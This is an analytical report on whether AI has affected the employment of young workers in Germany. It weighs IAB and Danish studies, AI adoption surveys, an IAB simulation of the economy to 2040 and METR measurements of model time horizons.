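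The recession is the best-supported explanation for the weak German comparison group. The IAB tested the recession's influence within Germany, but none of the three studies applies the same model to both countries. Across the euro area, the cooling of the labour market since 2023 has affected young workers more than the workforce as a whole, according to *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*, an analysis for the European Central Bank by Chaloupka and Dias da Silva (2026).

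Dismissal protection, a popular explanation, fits the evidence less well. It could explain why German workers over 30 have kept their jobs, but American employers, who can dismiss people far more easily, have also adjusted mainly by hiring fewer beginners. If anything, strict protection should make things worse for German entrants, because employers who cannot easily dismiss older staff can only cut hiring. None of the three studies tested this.

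Slower adoption of AI is a more plausible explanation. Only 5 per cent of German workplaces used generative AI in 2023, according to the IAB, and even in 2025 just under a quarter did. A technology that most employers had not yet introduced could hardly have changed their hiring much. A direct test would compare people and firms that use AI with similar ones that do not, but the German studies lacked the data for this.

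Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard made such a comparison in Denmark for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). In late 2023 and again in 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and office clerks, about their use of AI chatbots. They then linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbot use was already widespread, and many employers encouraged it, but it had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than 2 per cent. Workers saved only about 3 per cent of their time, and little of that gain went into their pay.

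The Danish result is stronger than an ordinary insignificant one because its confidence interval is narrow. It also counts against two of the explanations for the German figures. Danish employers can dismiss staff more easily than German ones, so protection from dismissal is unlikely to have kept the effect small. And if chatbots changed so little even among people who used them, faster adoption alone might not have produced a gap in Germany as large as the American one by 2024. But Humlum and Vestergaard's main estimates follow people who already worked in these occupations, so they could miss applicants whom employers never hired. The estimates also predate the AI agents that can carry out long tasks on their own.

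Apprenticeships could also have delayed any effect of AI in Germany. Someone who began a three-year apprenticeship in September 2022 signed the contract before ChatGPT came out and qualified in the summer of 2025. The number of newly qualified office clerks in 2025 therefore depends largely on what employers expected three years earlier, whereas an American firm that hires beginners straight from college can adjust its hiring from month to month.

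Apprentices may be better protected for another reason, if the Stanford economists are right about tacit knowledge. They spend much of their training at work, and at 21 they may know a firm's customers and routines better than a 25-year-old graduate does. The IAB's results give this idea little support so far, because the institute found its possible warning sign in non-academic occupations, where apprenticeships are common. These studies did not test either the delay or the protection. A first test could use the number of new training contracts for office clerks and IT specialists, since employers decide on those contracts with today's AI in view, about three years before the apprentices qualify.

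## How far AI had spread by 2025 and what was forecast

According to the dpa headline of 13 October, AI was not yet making employment shrink. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many German employers were using AI by 2025, when the study's figures end, and how long they had been using it. If hardly any employers used AI, stable employment would be no evidence of its effect on jobs.

### Workplaces that use AI

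The share of German workplaces using generative AI rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 24 per cent in 2025, and another 9 per cent planned to introduce it, according to Friedrich and Kagerl. Their survey, the IAB Establishment Panel, first asked about generative AI in 2025, so the figures for earlier years depend on employers remembering when they started using it. If they remembered correctly, only about a fifth of the workplaces using generative AI in 2025 (5 ÷ 24 = 0.21) had introduced it by the end of 2023. The others had used it for less than two years, some for only a few months.

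Among workplaces with 200 or more staff, 48 per cent used generative AI, compared with 21 per cent of those with fewer than ten. Workplaces with AI therefore employed almost 40 per cent of all employees covered by social insurance. The share of workplaces using generative AI was 59 per cent in information and communication, 50 per cent in finance and insurance, 21 per cent in manufacturing and 14 per cent in construction. The low figure for manufacturing makes generative AI a less likely explanation for the possible warning sign among young workers there. But that figure gives a small workshop the same weight as a car plant, and the big plants employ many of the sector's workers and probably use AI more often.

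Much of this use was shallow. Of the workplaces with AI, 90 per cent used generally available tools, 16 per cent used purchased models trained on their own data, and 6 per cent had developed a model themselves. Only 45 per cent had spent money on generative AI in the previous business year, usually 2024. That figure excludes workplaces that first subscribed in spring 2025, so the share of paying users was probably higher by the time of the survey. Still, an employer who pays nothing for AI has probably not reorganised a department around it, and without reorganisation, small time savings seldom add up to a whole job.

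Friedrich and Kagerl also cite a European Investment Bank survey in which German firms were about as likely to use AI as American ones. If that is right, slower adoption explains less of the difference between the German and American employment gaps than the 24 per cent figure suggests. American firms may still use AI more intensively, which a yes-or-no question would not show.

### Employees who use AI

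Many of the 40 per cent of employees who work at places with AI may not use it themselves, because a workplace counts as a user even if only one department uses AI. Employers are also unaware of some use, since a chatbot needs no installation and an employee can open a free account on her own phone. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Zika, Hassemer and colleagues, 2025) cites the DiWaBe 2.0 survey of 2024, which found that most employees who used AI at work mainly used applications their employer had not officially introduced. Staff may also have reason to keep quiet about their use, because only 21 per cent of the workplaces with AI had rules for it, and an employee who pastes a customer's letter into a chatbot often cannot know whether that is allowed.

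Friedrich and Kagerl therefore treat their result as a lower bound for use at work. They cite Bick and colleagues (2026), who found that 31 per cent of employees in Germany used AI in their jobs in 2025. If two thirds of these AI users worked at places that reported using AI, that group made up about 21 of every 100 employees. Those places employed 40 of every 100, so about half their staff would have used AI.

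### How large a trace to expect

With adoption at this level, even a considerable effect inside the workplaces that use AI would look small in national figures. Suppose that these workplaces employ 60 per cent of the young workers in highly exposed occupations, which is more than their 40 per cent of all employees because exposed staff and AI tend to be found together. If AI had led them to reduce the number of these young workers by 2 per cent by 2025, the fall across all workplaces would be

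0.60 × 2% = 1.2%

If AI had no effect elsewhere, this would produce a gap of 1.2 percentage points, the same gap the IAB found. The finding is therefore consistent with a modest effect among early adopters, but also with no effect at all, because chance or the recession can easily produce a gap this small.

The same arithmetic raises doubts about larger effects. Young people's employment in the ifo Institute's most exposed occupations was about 8 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in unexposed ones. For AI alone to explain this, workplaces with AI would have had to reduce their youngest staff by about 13 per cent (8 ÷ 0.60). That would be a large cut for employers, most of whom had less than two years' experience with the technology and many of whom had not paid for it.

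However, AI could affect employment at more workplaces than have adopted it. An employer who expects software to do junior work in two years may stop recruiting juniors now, before buying it, which would reduce employment at a workplace that answered "no" in the survey.

More often, employment changes only some time after a firm adopts AI. A firm that gives its accounts department a chatbot in autumn 2024 first has to find out which tasks the chatbot handles reliably. It may not factor in the time saved until it plans the next year's recruitment, and the number of staff falls later still. The effect would barely show in employment figures for 2025. Zika and colleagues compare AI with electrification, where firms took years to realise the full productivity gains.

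### Adoption figures for 2026

More recent surveys show wider use, but they count different things. *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026), a release from the digital industry association Bitkom, put the share of firms using AI at 41 per cent in January and early February 2026, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. It covers only firms with at least 20 employees and includes all kinds of AI, so its figure should be higher than the IAB's. Another Bitkom report (2026) gave 36 per cent for the summer of 2025. Each of these two surveys covered 604 firms, so the margin of error on the difference between them is about 5.5 points, and the rise from 36 to 41 per cent could be due to chance.

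*KI wird zum Infrastrukturstandard der deutschen Wirtschaft*, by the trade journalist Ute Pappelbaum (2026), reports a still higher figure from the ifo Institute's 2026 survey, in which more than half of firms used AI. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives a lower figure of 20 per cent for small and medium-sized firms. It was published in July 2026, but an earlier paper from Zimmermann's employer, the state-owned development bank KfW (2026), shows that the figure refers to use between 2022 and 2024.

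Even in 2026, only 15 per cent of people aged 16 and over used AI every day, although 58 per cent used it at work or privately, according to a telephone survey by Bitkom (2026).

Bitkom's survey of early 2026 also contains the most direct evidence that AI has already led to job cuts in Germany. Among the firms questioned, apparently only those that use AI, 19 per cent said they had cut jobs because of it. That would be about 8 per cent of all firms with 20 or more employees (0.19 × 41%). The figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has had no effect on employment, but it does not show how many jobs were cut. A firm that cut one reception job counts as much as one that closed a call centre, and either may have hired elsewhere. Managers may also prefer to blame new technology for cuts they made because orders were falling.

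### The IAB's simulation of the next 15 years

Zika and colleagues, from the IAB, the vocational training institute BIBB and the economic research firm GWS, estimated how a much wider spread of AI could affect the German economy. They ran one model of the economy twice, once with past trends continuing and once with extra assumptions about AI. Nothing else changed, so any difference between the two runs comes from those assumptions. The researchers say the exercise is meant to establish orders of magnitude, not to predict the future exactly.

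The reference scenario leaves out the extra assumptions but includes an ageing population and continuing digitalisation. In it, Germany has about 0.9 million fewer people in work in 2040 than in 2023. For the AI scenario, the researchers examined 63 industries and judged that AI would spread in 43 of them, at four different speeds. The table gives the main assumptions, which are upper limits. An industry can fall below them, and some have no prospect of extra sales.

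| Speed at which AI spreads in an industry | Saving on materials and other inputs after 15 years | Extra demand from new business models | Rise in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3.8% | 6.3% | 5% |
| Moderate | 7.5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Fast | 11.3% | 18.8% | 15% |
| Very fast | 15% | 25% | 20% |

The researchers added almost 200 billion euros of investment in AI data centres, as well as spending on software and training. They also added cheaper imports because they assumed that AI would lower costs abroad too.

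Under these assumptions, the economy grows by 0.8 percentage points more per year than in the reference scenario. After 15 years, about 790,000 of the reference scenario's jobs no longer exist and about 790,000 others have replaced them. Total employment is therefore close to that of the reference scenario, rather than today's level, and in that scenario the workforce shrinks for demographic reasons.

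The largest gain is in IT and information services, with about 110,000 more people employed than without the extra AI. Education also gains, partly because employees need training, and hotels, restaurants and shops benefit from higher incomes. The largest loss, about 120,000 people, is in business services such as typing and call centres. Warehousing loses almost as many, because firms that waste less material have less to store. Employment in health care is also lower, though Zika and colleagues point out that this could ease staff shortages.

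The net effect of zero is sensitive to the assumptions because it is the difference between two large numbers. If the AI scenario created a fifth fewer new jobs (632,000 instead of 790,000) and job losses stayed the same, employment would end up 158,000 lower. Zika and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on new business models. If German firms failed to develop them or fell behind foreign competitors, the effect on employment would be considerably more negative over the whole period.

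The simulation reveals little about career entrants because it sorts jobs into 41,472 combinations of industry, occupation and skill level, but not by age. If a tax office hires an experienced adviser instead of a beginner, nothing changes in the model as long as both jobs belong to the same combination. There could therefore be a lasting shortage of first jobs even if the simulated net effect on employment is zero.

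### Why employment can rise at first

In the first year of the AI scenario, employment is about 50,000 higher than in the reference scenario. It is almost 100,000 lower in the fifth year and about 80,000 lower in the tenth, before the gap closes. Employment rises at first because people have to build data centres, put old records into usable form, adapt software and train staff before firms can save work with AI. In the model, new business models add even more to early demand for labour.

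An insurer with 100 claims clerks, for example, might want AI to settle simple claims. In the first year it hires four people to prepare its data and test the system. The clerks carry on as before because nobody trusts the results yet, so the insurer employs 104 people. By the third year the system works, two of the four specialists have moved on and ten clerks have left without being replaced, leaving 92 employees. Anyone who looked only at the first year would conclude that AI creates jobs and miss the later fall in employment.

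This pattern could explain a little of the growth in exposed occupations since 2022, because the people who introduce AI mostly work in such occupations, but it cannot explain much of the 5 to 6 point lead among workers over 30. Germany has about 46 million people in work, so even 50,000 extra jobs are only about 0.1 per cent of the total.

### Two futures with the same total

Zika and colleagues' scenario implies that total employment stays stable, at least to within a few tenths of a per cent. The same would be expected if AI made little difference. In the worst year they report, the net loss is almost 100,000 jobs, about as many as the IAB expects Germany to lose in 2026 for other reasons. No one could therefore tell from the national total whether the scenario had come true or AI had made little difference.

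Output per worker would be more informative. In the AI scenario, the economy produces 11.3 per cent more after 15 years with about the same number of workers, whereas if AI mattered little, output per worker would follow its earlier trend. But a difference of 0.8 percentage points in one year's growth could just as well come from government spending or strong exports, so it would have to persist for several years to be evidence of AI's effect.

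Shifts between industries would also help, if business services shrank while IT services grew faster than before. But these shifts are slow. A loss of 120,000 jobs over 15 years averages 8,000 a year, and a single industry can easily lose that many in a recession.

A comparison of workplaces could give an answer sooner. Friedrich and Kagerl know when each workplace introduced generative AI and what kinds of staff it had in mid-2022. Researchers could follow these workplaces and check whether those that adopted AI in 2023 or 2024 later hired fewer beginners than similar workplaces that did not adopt it. Hiring should change similarly in both groups if AI has little effect. If AI is changing employment as the simulation assumes, adopters should need fewer people for some tasks and more for others. Young, large and exporting firms adopt AI more often and may grow at a different pace regardless,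 so the comparison would have to include the years before adoption.

### More capable models since 2025

The models that German employers could use in 2025 were much weaker than those available at the end of 2026. METR, an American research organisation, tracks this by measuring models' time horizons, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the leading model had reached about five hours on METR's software tasks by January 2026, soon after the German figures end. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons had reached up to 27 hours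 on a new set of harder tasks and were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent whatever the assumptions. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks are systematically off.

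A longer time horizon does not translate directly into fewer jobs, because an employer has to deal with the failures. Suppose a task takes an employee five hours, AI gets it right half the time, and checking the result takes one hour. If the employee does the failed half herself, the average time per task is

1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 hours

which saves 30 per cent. If checking takes two and a half hours, as it might with a complicated tax return, the average is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 hours and AI saves nothing. With a success rate of 80 per cent and one hour of checking, the average falls to 2 hours. For employment, then, reliability and the cost of checking can matter more than the length of the longest task a model sometimes completes.

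Ordinary work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons based on METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Progress has been slower on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. A payroll clerk's work includes both calculating deductions, which are easy to check, and deciding whether to challenge a manager's time sheet, which takes judgement.

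The capability of AI models is not enough to predict when they will affect employment, but more capable models can shorten the delay before they do. An employer who already subscribes to a chatbot receives a better model whenever the supplier updates it, without making a new investment decision or installing anything new. Most German workplaces with AI use generally available tools of this kind. They had learned by 2025 what the weaker models could do, so they may need less time to change their hiring in response to the stronger ones.
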